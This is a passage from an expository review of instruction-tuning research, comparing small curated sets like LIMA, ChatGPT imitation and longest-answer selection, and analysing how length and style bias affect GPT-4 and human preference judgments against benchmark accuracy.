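| 30B, LIMA (1,000) | 0.439 | 0.456 | 46.8 | – |
| 30B, Instruct subset (1,000) | 0.466 | 0.582 | 48.1 | 20.5% |
| 30B, full Instruct (56,200) | 0.461 | 0.602 | 50.2 | 39.3% |
| 30B, subset and LIMA (2,000) | 0.452 | 0.512 | 48.5 | 46.7% |

At 30B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model to the full-data model 60.7% of the time and to the subset model 79.5% of the time, but the LIMA model scored lower than both on the Gauntlet. The 7B results conflict in the same way, although GPT-4 only narrowly preferred LIMA to the full Instruct set.

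At 30B, the LIMA model's benchmark deficit comes entirely from reading comprehension, where it scored 0.456 and the full-data model scored 0.602. The LIMA model was slightly ahead across the other four categories, averaging about 0.435 against 0.426. Roughly three quarters of Instruct-v3's tokens come from material built on long passages, so the full-data model was trained on the kind of task where it did better.

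Benchmarks can also be sensitive to style. On some of the Gauntlet's question-answering tests, a response counts as right only if it starts with the expected answer. A model that has learned to acknowledge the question first could lose marks even when its response contains the right answer. This probably doesn't fully explain the 30B LIMA model's lower scores, because it also trailed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It scored 75.3%, about the same as the base model, while the subset model scored 85.2%.

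Jha and colleagues saved each model at several points in training and kept the version with the best Gauntlet score, so their selection did not favor the judge's preferences. Zhou and colleagues had picked theirs by hand, using 50 development prompts. The LIMA models in Jha and colleagues' comparison were behind even at their best benchmark scores.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the researchers trained each model only once and couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs. MMLU scores are especially uninformative about the 7B models, which all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

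### How much of the preference was length?

Jha and colleagues read sample answers and found that the LIMA models tended to write more and to use bullet points. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer verbose answers, but they did not compare the lengths of winning and losing answers. Two of their printed examples show why this comparison matters.

In one example, the user asks how a non-academic can tell whether scholars use and accept a book. The 7B model tuned on LIMA gave three bullet points totaling about 170 words. Each ends by repeating that the book is then a reliable source in the field, and one of them confuses a journal's review of a book with publication in the journal. The model tuned on the full Instruct set took about 70 words to recommend looking for citations, university syllabi and journal reviews. The longer answer's advice is no more useful, so a judge that preferred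 it would probably be responding to its style.

The other example supports the opposite conclusion. The prompt asks the model to play a climber reaching the summit of Everest and to describe the climber's emotions and the view. The 30B LIMA model answered in character. The model tuned on the Instruct subset wrote an answer of about the same length but addressed the climber instead, warning about the cold and offering congratulations on the achievement. A judge would be right to prefer LIMA's answer here, and length would not explain the preference.

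Length alone could produce preferences almost as large as those in the table. In Dubois and colleagues' test of AlpacaEval's baseline model, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones 64.3% of the time, and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones 77.1% of the time. LIMA's 60.7% against the full-data model is below both figures, and its 79.5% against the subset model is slightly above the larger one. The comparison is rough, since the judges and prompts differ and concise answers can lose content as well as words, but it means that LIMA's wins are not evidence of better content without further analysis.

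Jha and colleagues also tested whether the LIMA models won because the test prompts resembled their training examples. When they repeated the comparison on 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's own test set, GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models to those tuned on Instruct data alone. At 30B, the LIMA model beat the model tuned on both kinds of data 66.9% of the time, up from 53.3% on LIMA's prompts. Familiar prompts therefore don't explain LIMA's success. The result makes length bias a more likely explanation, because Instruct questions often need only a short answer, and extra paragraphs add less to an answer about two instruments than to a response to a request for advice.

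Preferences on math problems can be checked against right answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand worked examples from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the math-tuned model 46.5%. GPT-4o, given the LIMA study's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA model's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the math-tuned model's on 0.24%.

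These figures imply that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems. The math-tuned model was right on 46.5% of them and LIMA failed to win on only 15.6%, so LIMA beat a right answer on at least 30.9%. LIMA itself was right on at most 14.7%, and subtracting that from 30.9% leaves 16.2%.

The math-tuned model's format may also have counted against it, because it had learned to write chains of sub-questions followed by a marker and a final answer. GPT-4o did better on questions that require combining several facts, choosing the more accurate task-tuned model 57% of the time and the LIMA model 20%. But the math result shows that a capable judge following the LIMA study's instructions can still prefer a chatty wrong answer.

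### A different thousand for each test

On the Gauntlet average, Jha and colleagues found that a 30B model trained on 1,000 random Instruct examples did as well as one trained on all 56,200, and a 7B model trained on 5,000 examples did almost as well as one trained on 59,300. Small subsets were therefore enough on this measure, even without careful curation. No preference judge scored these results, so they don't need to be discounted for judges' bias toward longer answers.

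This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis fairly well. If the base model already has most of the ability, more examples of the same kind should add little. Even the full Instruct-v1 set raised the 7B model's average by only 0.027. But averages can hide gains on particular tests, such as the two-point MMLU difference between the full set and the subset at 30B. *Represented but misread* (2026) also notes that later work has qualified the hypothesis with evidence that gains keep growing with more tuning data.

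A thousand examples were also enough to do well in GPT-4's preference judgments, but only when they came from LIMA. The thousand-example Instruct subset matched the full Instruct set on the benchmarks, but it lost to LIMA in about four out of five comparisons. More Instruct data did improve the preference results. The full set won 39.3% of its comparisons with LIMA, nearly twice the subset's 20.5%, though it still lost to a set one fifty-sixth its size. Whether a thousand examples are enough therefore depends on the test and the kind of example.

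Developers can avoid much of this choice by combining the two kinds of data. At 7B, the model tuned on LIMA and 5,000 Instruct examples beat the LIMA model 65.1% of the time and made up some of the LIMA model's deficit on the benchmarks. At 30B, the model tuned on a thousand examples from each set won 46.7% of the time against the LIMA model, close to a tie, and scored 0.452 on the Gauntlet, between 0.439 for LIMA alone and 0.466 for the Instruct subset alone. Jha and colleagues call this the "best of both worlds", which slightly overstates the benchmark results.

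At 7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LIMA's thousand long answers plus five thousand mostly short ones to the model trained on LIMA alone. The short answers might have been expected to make the model terser and less attractive to a judge that favors length, so style alone may not explain the result. Perhaps the extra examples improved the content of its answers, but they did not obviously remove the style. Asked about the scholarly book, this model answered with bullet points under bold labels and a closing summary.

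## Models tuned to imitate ChatGPT

People wrote most of LIMA's thousand answers, but many other tuning sets of 2023 came from ChatGPT. Developers collected ChatGPT's answers and trained smaller open models to reproduce them, a method known as model imitation. This cost much less than paying people to write answers. Early reports were enthusiastic, and Vicuna's developers estimated that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

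Seven researchers at Berkeley were hopeful too. AIhub's *Koala* (2023) presents their LLaMA model, tuned partly on ChatGPT's answers, and reports that people rated it as competitive with existing models. About a month later, the same researchers and one colleague reached a much more skeptical conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Crowd workers rated imitation models about as highly as ChatGPT, although tuning had barely improved the models' scores on tests with right answers. The researchers concluded that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge.

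### Training sets and judges

The researchers tuned the base models GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main training set combined about 50,000 conversations that users posted on the website ShareGPT, ChatGPT's answers to about 24,000 questions from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

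Most of these imitation sets are far larger than those used in small-data tuning. LIMA's answers total about 0.7 million tokens, so the largest imitation set is roughly 200 times as big. Even 20 million tokens, the smallest size at which the researchers report style measurements, is about 30 times as big. The study is still relevant to small-data tuning because it tracks which qualities improve as the data grows, and because the same mechanism could operate in a smaller set.

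About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts. The researchers left out prompts that closely resembled the training data. They also left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers couldn't review those reliably.

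### High ratings and flat test scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Like LIMA's 43% against GPT-4, this figure includes ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the model's win rate was about 50% if 40% of the verdicts were ties, and about 60% if 20% were. The researchers don't report ties separately, but a result anywhere near parity was striking for a 13-billion-parameter model.

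GPT-4 gave lower ratings. In the published chart, its figure for the 13B model is below 50% at every amount of training data, so the researchers' description of a "slightly larger" preference for ChatGPT seems an understatement. Both judges' ratings stayed roughly flat as the training data grew but rose with the size of the base model.

The checked-answer benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval (a coding test), and Natural Questions, whose answers are short facts such as the year a team last won a title. The 2024 revision of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added the math problems of GSM8K. On all four, the models tuned on the broad mixture did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, even with more data.

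The researchers also tried targeted imitation. For Natural Questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions and answers, few enough to count as small-data tuning. For summarization, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 posts and tested the models on news articles. The summary scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model and tuning set | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
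|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no tuning | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, targeted imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, no tuning | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B, broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, targeted imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, broad imitation lowered the 13B model's score by a quarter, while training on the 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the base model and ChatGPT. The summarization results fit the researchers' account less well. The researchers call the gain from broad imitation slight, but at 7B it was 6.6 points, nearly as much as the 7.1 points from targeted data. However, a model could raise its ROUGE-1 score just by learning to write in the style of a summary.

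### Tone first, lists later

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, the similarity between its two sets gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect from the models.

| Measure | LLaMA, no tuning | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
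|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

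The model matched ChatGPT's tone first, sounding authoritative as often as ChatGPT did by 20 million tokens. By then it had also closed about 80% of the gap in length correlation, but only about half the gap in its use of lists. It had closed nearly all of the list gap at 150 million tokens. Its accuracy on Natural Questions did not improve at any point.

Crowd ratings stayed roughly flat while the model was still learning when to write lists, so the extra lists probably did little to raise them. If style impressed the judges, most of the effect must have come from features the model learned early, such as tone and length.

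The paper prints one example in full, in which a user asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a system by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) using the rewards that follow its actions. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes learning less noisy. ChatGPT answered with an overview, three numbered points and a closing summary, most of which was correct.

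Like ChatGPT's answer, the imitation model's had an overview, a numbered list and a summary, and its last paragraph opened with the same four words. Its first point was that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. Its third was that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", although the actor is the policy. The other two points were also wrong. The researchers call the answer "completely inaccurate". That is slightly harsh, because the overview correctly says that actor-critic methods combine a policy with a value estimate. Still, a reader who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

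### Why the crowd workers were impressed

Gudibande and colleagues argue that crowd workers who lack expertise or have little time are easily misled by answers that sound confident. This is plausible, especially since Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive text. But the imitation study doesn't test it directly. The researchers didn't fact-check the answers the crowd had rated or compare answers with the same content in different styles, so we can't tell how many of the votes were due to style.

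The imitation models surely deserved some of their votes, because they stayed on task while the untuned models often failed to follow instructions. Many requests also depend little on factual knowledge. In a sample of 50 queries from the ShareGPT data, 31% asked the model to write something and only 16% were general questions. If the 255 test prompts had a similar mix, an imitation model could have done well on many of them without knowing much more than its base model.

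The effect of model size also counts against a purely stylistic explanation. Larger base models got better ratings and better benchmark scores, so the judges were apparently responding to something besides a format that every tuned model had learned. But larger models may copy style more closely, and the researchers don't report style measurements by size.

Leaving out coding prompts probably helped the imitation models. Broad imitation had not improved their HumanEval scores, and people who can run a program can quickly tell whether it works. The 70% therefore applies to general requests in English, judged by people who mostly weren't experts.

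More imitation data also made the models less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how often a model produces offensive text, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. The knowledge tests don't measure this benefit. The 2023 abstract calls model imitation "a false promise", while the revised 2024 abstract acknowledges that it "can be useful for training models to follow instructions".

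### Benchmarks that penalize a chatty answer

Style may have affected the benchmark scores, as on some of the Gauntlet's tests. Natural Questions uses exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer is the same as one on a list, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets no credit if the listed answer is "1995".

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgment on answers to 301 of the questions. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. Ten systems built specifically for question answering scored only 13 to 22 points higher by human judgment than by exact match, so exact match underrated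 the general-purpose model far more.

A five-point fall after broad imitation could therefore come entirely from wordier answers. The gain from targeted imitation is doubtful for the same reason. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep the answers in that set to a few words, and exact match favors short answers, so part of the difference between 15 and 27 may be due to style. The test prompt asked for one or two words and gave three sample answers, which should have limited the problem, but the paper elsewhere describes the same test as having no samples.

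A model's style can also affect its MMLU score. Gudibande and colleagues took the option letter that the model gave the highest probability as its next token, rather than reading its written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of scoring with models' written answers. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the two methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token but 41.0% by written answer. A chat model may be likely to begin with "Sure", which makes the probabilities of the letters less informative. The Mistral models lost less than a point, so the penalty depends on the model. Gudibande and colleagues also put five solved questions in the prompt, which Wang and colleagues did not, and this may have reduced the penalty.

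In Zheng and colleagues' test, LLaMA-7B gained almost 12 points on MMLU after tuning on a full collection of ShareGPT conversations, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found no gain from similar data. Training settings may explain some of the difference. Gudibande and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.002, which is 40 times the rate that *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) used with the same batch size. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Unless 0.002 is a misprint, steps that large could have damaged knowledge the base model already had.

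The imitation models did much worse than ChatGPT on the same tests. But the evidence that they learned ChatGPT's tone and layout is stronger than the evidence that they learned nothing else.

### Format before accuracy in smaller sets

Raghavendra and colleagues found the same order of learning with far less data. They tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or a full training set, for math problems and for questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Nearly all the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. "Formatting" here means the layout of a worked solution, not the manner of a chatbot, but the model still learned the form of an answer well before it got the answer right. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a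 similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model, which needed only minimal tuning to learn the form and improved its reasoning later, through reinforcement learning.

Comparisons of tuned models with their base models help explain why models learn form so quickly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) finds that the two agree on the most likely next token at most positions in an answer. Where they differ, the tokens are mainly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. If tuning has to change only those choices, the tuning set doesn't need to be large.

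Ghosh and colleagues used the same method to compare two kinds of tuning. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the changes were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences. Going from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly change the scores GPT-4 Turbo gave the answers, including those for factuality. Training all the weights spread the changes through the whole answer and made factuality worse.

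They also found that copying a style can introduce errors. Some of their models began with a correct answer and then added invented details, imitating the long answers in the training set. Models tuned on shortened versions of the same answers did this less. If a judge likes detail and doesn't check it, tuning on long answers could raise a model's win rate while making it less accurate.

Gudibande and colleagues had also worried that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess, so they suggested that developers might do better not to imitate stronger models at all. Later work supports the concern about guessing. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites several controlled studies in which tuning on facts the base model hadn't learned increased hallucination, meaning confident false statements.

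### Imitation that raised accuracy

The advice against imitating stronger models has held up less well. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a much larger model's written reasoning got 88.5% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition with checked answers. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the same competition after tuning on 817 examples. These models learned from worked solutions to hard problems, so their training is closer to the targeted imitation of 2023 than to the broad kind. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites the Berkeley study for the narrower point that a model can copy its teacher's answer style closely and still be less competent.

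Copied form can sometimes be useful. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports better reasoning after tuning on a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples, and its subtitle states that "structure, not content, is what matters" in such examples. The structure of a worked solution can help a model reach the right answer, but the numbered list in the actor-critic example only made four false statements easier to read.

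## Tuning on the thousand longest answers

If judges favor long answers, a developer can try to win comparisons by training a model only on long answers. Zhao and colleagues tried this by tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on the thousand examples with the longest answers in Alpaca's 52,000, ignoring quality. GPT-4 then compared this model with one tuned on LIMA's thousand curated examples. The longest-answers model won 46.3% of the comparisons and lost 28.3%, for a win rate of 59% when ties count as half a win.

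Accuracy would not have been a reason to pick these thousand examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers, some of which are known to be wrong or to contain invented facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already rated these answers for AlpaGasus, an earlier selection that kept only those scoring at least 4.5 out of 5. It gave most of the thousand longest a 3.5.

Length bias could explain this result. GPT-4's instructions listed "level of details" among the qualities to rate and didn't warn against favoring length, so a model that had only learned to write more could have done well. Zhao and colleagues ran several tests for this and call the results "conclusive evidence" that length bias doesn't explain their model's success. The tests make length alone an unlikely explanation, but they are much weaker evidence against the wider possibility of style bias.

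### Answers about as long as LIMA's

The longest-answers model's answers to the 1,030 test prompts were on average about as long as the LIMA model's, so it can't have won simply by writing more overall.

But two models can have the same average length even when one writes the longer answer to almost every prompt. Suppose one model writes 200 tokens on each of 100 prompts. Another writes 165 tokens on 98 of them and gets stuck in a loop on the other two, producing 1,915 tokens each time. Both average 200 tokens, yet the first model's answer is longer on 98 prompts. Something like this may have happened here, since the LIMA model sometimes repeated itself. Asked for a five-day Swiss itinerary, it recommended the same restaurant several times for one day, listed "City Tour" five times and broke off on the third day. GPT-4 would be right to prefer almost any complete itinerary to that one, so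 we could learn little from that preference about whether it favors longer answers.

Zhao and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives each model's win rate, uncorrected for length, with its average answer length in parentheses. The lengths are almost certainly in characters. The paper doesn't give a unit, but the Mistral model that averages 937 here averages 184 tokens in another test.

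| Tuning set | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca (52,000) | 2.74% (586) | 3.42% (450) | 3.90% (556) |
| LIMA (1,000) | 2.74% (1,360) | 6.76% (1,197) | 5.64% (1,097) |
| Alpaca's longest (1,000) | 3.16% (1,810) | 7.13% (937) | 4.80% (1,104) |
| Longest, rewritten | 6.00% (1,732) | 11.74% (1,170) | 8.44% (1,646) |
| Longest, rewritten, with training noise | 7.88% (1,801) | 11.94% (1,199) | 8.76% (1,582) |

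At 7B, the longest-answers model scored slightly higher than LIMA, but its answers were a third longer. On Mistral, it scored higher with shorter answers, which is better evidence against length bias. On Llama 2 13B, the lengths were equal and LIMA scored higher, and GPT-4 also preferred LIMA when it compared the two directly. With 805 prompts, all three gaps are small enough to be chance, so the two training sets were roughly level on this benchmark before any rewriting.

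The original win over LIMA also depends on how the models were trained. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA and on Alpaca's thousand longest answers, using 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes through the data. GPT-4o, told to ignore length, preferred the longest-answers model for some combinations and the LIMA model for others. Moon and colleagues say that Alpaca's longest answers were still "arguably" the better set with the best settings they found.

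### Changing the length of the answers

In another test, Zhao and colleagues doubled the maximum length of their models' answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer from their best 7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but the model's win rate fell slightly, from 7.88% to 7.83%. They concluded that length alone has no significant influence on the benchmark.

This test is weaker than it looks, because raising the limit only changes answers that would have exceeded the old one. At most about a fifth of the answers can have been that long, or the average would have been well above 1,801 characters. The training answers averaged fewer than about 350 tokens, so an answer of more than 2,048 tokens was probably rambling or repeating itself. The test shows that the judge doesn't reward such long answers for getting even longer, but it provides little evidence about whether the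 judge would prefer an ordinary 300-word answer to an equally good one of 150 words. The same objection applies to *TACOS* (2025), which selects a thousand examples by a different method and also found that doubling the limit often lengthened answers without necessarily raising the win rate.

The researchers then lengthened the competitors' answers by blocking the special token that ends an answer until the 150th position. They did this for the models tuned on full Alpaca and on a thousand AlpaGasus examples. The competitors' average length was then close to that of the longest-answers model, but GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still clearly preferred the longest-answers model.

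Blocking the token makes a model keep writing after it has finished its answer. The extra text is likely to repeat the answer or drift off the subject, and a judge should mark it down, as GPT-4 did with the repeated answers in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. So the longest-answers model may have won this test partly because blocking the token made the other models' answers worse.

Asking for a certain length in the prompt is fairer, since the model can then plan its answer. This worked with Mistral 7B but not with Llama 2 7B. When the researchers asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, its answers averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-answers model. In a second comparison, they asked the AlpaGasus model for paragraphs and told the longest-answers model to "answer in as few words as possible". The AlpaGasus model then averaged 143 tokens and the longest-answers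 model 158. Both judges preferred the longest-answers model in both comparisons.

The first of these results is the best evidence from the length-matching tests. The winner wrote slightly less than the loser, so average length can't explain the win. But a model tuned mostly on short answers may still be bad at writing full paragraphs on request, so the prompt could have handicapped it. The researchers also didn't run either kind of length matching against LIMA, the strongest of the three competitors.

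Zhao and colleagues also tracked one model during training and found that, after an early stage, its answers got shorter while its win rate kept rising. This is further evidence that the judge wasn't just rewarding length. They take it as a sign that the model was learning "more refined structures", but a judge's preference for structure could itself be a style bias.

### People told to ignore length

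Human raters preferred the longest-answers model to the one tuned on full Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgments on 100 prompts, so its success was not just an artifact of using models as judges.

The instructions asked raters to judge helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and not to choose an answer "only because of the length". But on AlpacaEval this model's answers were three times as long as the full-Alpaca model's, and raters may not have ignored a difference that large. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its human raters chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters. The 71.0% is only seven points higher. The comparison is rough, because longer answers may often have been better in both studies, but a modest length bias could account for much of the result.

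With only 100 prompts, the margin of error could be up to nine points either way. The researchers also didn't ask people to compare the longest-answers model with LIMA, so the headline result depends on model judges.

### Rewriting the thousand answers

The largest gains came from a step called refinement. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained why each of the thousand answers was not good in terms of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. It then wrote a better answer "while preserving the same content". The prompt listed adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words" as possible changes.

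Tuning Llama 2 7B on the rewritten answers raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 3.16% to 6.00% while its average answer length fell slightly, so greater length can't explain the gain. The evidence is stronger with Evol-Instruct, a collection of 70,000 more complex examples. Rewriting its thousand longest answers made the tuned model's own answers about 31% shorter, and the win rate still rose from 4.09% to 5.12%. The gains on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B are harder to interpret because those models' answers also became 25% and 49% longer.

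None of this is evidence against style bias. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to keep the content but asked for bullet points and fuller wording, which a style-biased judge would reward. Four of the prompt's five review criteria also appear in the judge's instructions for the direct comparisons, so GPT-3.5 edited the training answers largely to the judge's criteria. In those comparisons, the rewritten set beat LIMA 59.9% to 20.2%, averaged over the three base models.

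Still, the changes may have gone beyond style. GPT-3.5 could have added useful details and corrected some of text-davinci-003's mistakes. The researchers made neither a version of the training set with only the layout changed nor one with only the errors fixed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from layout and how much from corrections.

Rewriting the answers seems to have mattered far more than choosing long ones. Other researchers had used a stronger model to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca answers, and a Llama 2 7B model tuned on that collection scored 5.93%, compared with 6.00% for the rewritten thousand. Without rewriting, the scores were 2.74% for the full collection and 3.16% for the longest thousand. Rewriting therefore added about three points in both cases, while selecting the longest thousand added less than half a point. This is good evidence that a thousand examples are enough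 to score well with this judge, but not that they should be the longest thousand.

A later result is similar. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, tuned Mistral 7B on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. They scored the models using Dubois and colleagues' statistical correction for length. The model tuned on about 5,000 random examples scored 11.1%, and the one tuned on the 5,000 longest scored 8.9%.

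The last improvement came from NEFTune, a training method that adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method raised the score of a Llama 2 7B model tuned on Alpaca from 29.79% to 64.69% on the first version of AlpacaEval. Combined with the rewritten answers, it raised the score of Zhao and colleagues' 7B model from 6.00% to 7.88%, with little change in length. It added 0.3 points or less on the other two base models.

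The model scored 7.88%, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model, which scored 4.96% after training on 27,000 examples and about three million human preferences. That is impressive for a thousand examples, though GPT-4 Turbo's answers were still preferred more than nine times out of ten. The gains on MT-Bench were much smaller. Rewriting and noise together raised the 7B model's score from 3.96 to 4.28 out of 10, and only brought the Mistral model level with LIMA, at 6.18.

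### Scores on tests with right answers

Zhao and colleagues also used four multiple-choice tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on benchmarks with known correct answers. They left out a fifth, HellaSwag, because some of its questions came from wikiHow articles that were also in LIMA's training set. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 53.1%. Tuning it on the longest answers added about one point, while tuning on LIMA raised the average to 55.9% and tuning on the rewritten set raised it to 56.4%.

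These scores show that the rewritten set didn't lose accuracy in gaining GPT-4's preference. But they don't support GPT-4's preference for the unrewritten set over LIMA, because that set scored nearly two points lower than LIMA.

The separate scores also show that the improvement was narrow.

| Test | Base model | Full Alpaca | Longest, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 52.99 | 53.92 | 56.74 |
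| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 46.56 | 47.05 | 46.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 38.97 | 40.32 | 49.59 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 73.72 | 71.82 | 72.45 |
| Average | 53.1 | 53.3 | 56.4 |

TruthfulQA accounts for about four fifths of the gain over the base model, while the MMLU score barely changed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Training on GPT-3.5's careful explanations may make a model less likely to repeat them, even if it has learned no new facts. This would benefit users and fit the superficial alignment hypothesis.

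Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers work well because they contain more for the model to learn. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. This is weak support for the suggestion, because a longer text has more chances to activate features whether or not it teaches anything useful.

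Their other results are less favorable. They tested Llama 2 13B on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether an answer follows instructions such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. The model tuned on all of Alpaca followed every instruction in 36.2% of the prompts, and the one tuned on the thousand longest answers did so in 19.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' study, which used the same base model, GPT-4 had preferred the responses of the model tuned on the longest answers, so its preference evidently didn't depend much on following such instructions exactly.

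### When the longer answer is also more helpful

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, treats detail as part of what tuning should teach, whereas the tests so far treat it as something to control for. Shen argues that if the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, developers should pick examples that show the style people find helpful, and choosing long answers is a crude way to do this.

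Shen tuned Llama 2 7B on the thousand longest Alpaca answers and had GPT-4 compare it with a model tuned on the full set. On one group of 252 test prompts, the model tuned on the longest answers won 151 comparisons, tied 36 and lost 65, for a win rate of 67%. But with the WizardLM collection, the model tuned on the thousand longest answers lost to the one tuned on all 70,000, and Shen had to use 4,200 to win.

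On seven checked-answer benchmarks, the model tuned on Alpaca's thousand longest answers averaged 49.9%, compared with 47.4% for the base model, 47.9% for a model tuned on a thousand random answers and 46.2% for one tuned on all of Alpaca. This suggests that the long examples did not harm accuracy and may have improved it. With WizardLM, however, the longest answers did no better than random ones.

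To see what GPT-4 was rewarding, Shen sampled 50 of the 151 wins and read GPT-4's explanations. In 33 of them, both answers followed the instruction about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. The human annotator agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. A worse answer won because it was more detailed in only 4 cases. In the remaining 13, the winner was presumably better in some other way.

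These counts separate harmless preferences from mistakes, but they probably understate the mistakes, because the annotator had seen GPT-4's verdict and reasons and so was more likely to agree. Shen prints two examples from the 33, and one is hard to accept. The user asked which of several listed categories the magazine *Inc.* belongs to. The full-Alpaca model correctly answered "Business News". The other model wrote a paragraph about the magazine's topics and circulation but never named a category. GPT-4 gave the short answer 7 and the paragraph 9, and wrote that the extra information "was not asked for".

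The other example is more debatable. Asked for the most common topics in computer science interviews, the full-Alpaca model named five sensible ones in a sentence. The longest-answers model listed 29, including blockchain, virtual reality and game development, and GPT-4 gave it 10 out of 10. The longer list doesn't identify the most common topics, as the question asked, though some job seekers would be glad to have it.

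Shen also repeated the comparisons with different judging instructions, dropping "level of details" from the criteria and telling GPT-4 not to let length influence it. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time, so the original wording wasn't responsible for the result. But GPT-4 may still have favored longer answers despite the instruction, which would also produce high agreement.

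Selecting by length also changes the mix of tasks. Instructions to write, generate, create or compose something make up 70% of the thousand Alpaca examples with the longest answers. A model tuned on them is trained on far more writing tasks, which could improve the content of its answers to similar prompts as well as lengthen them.

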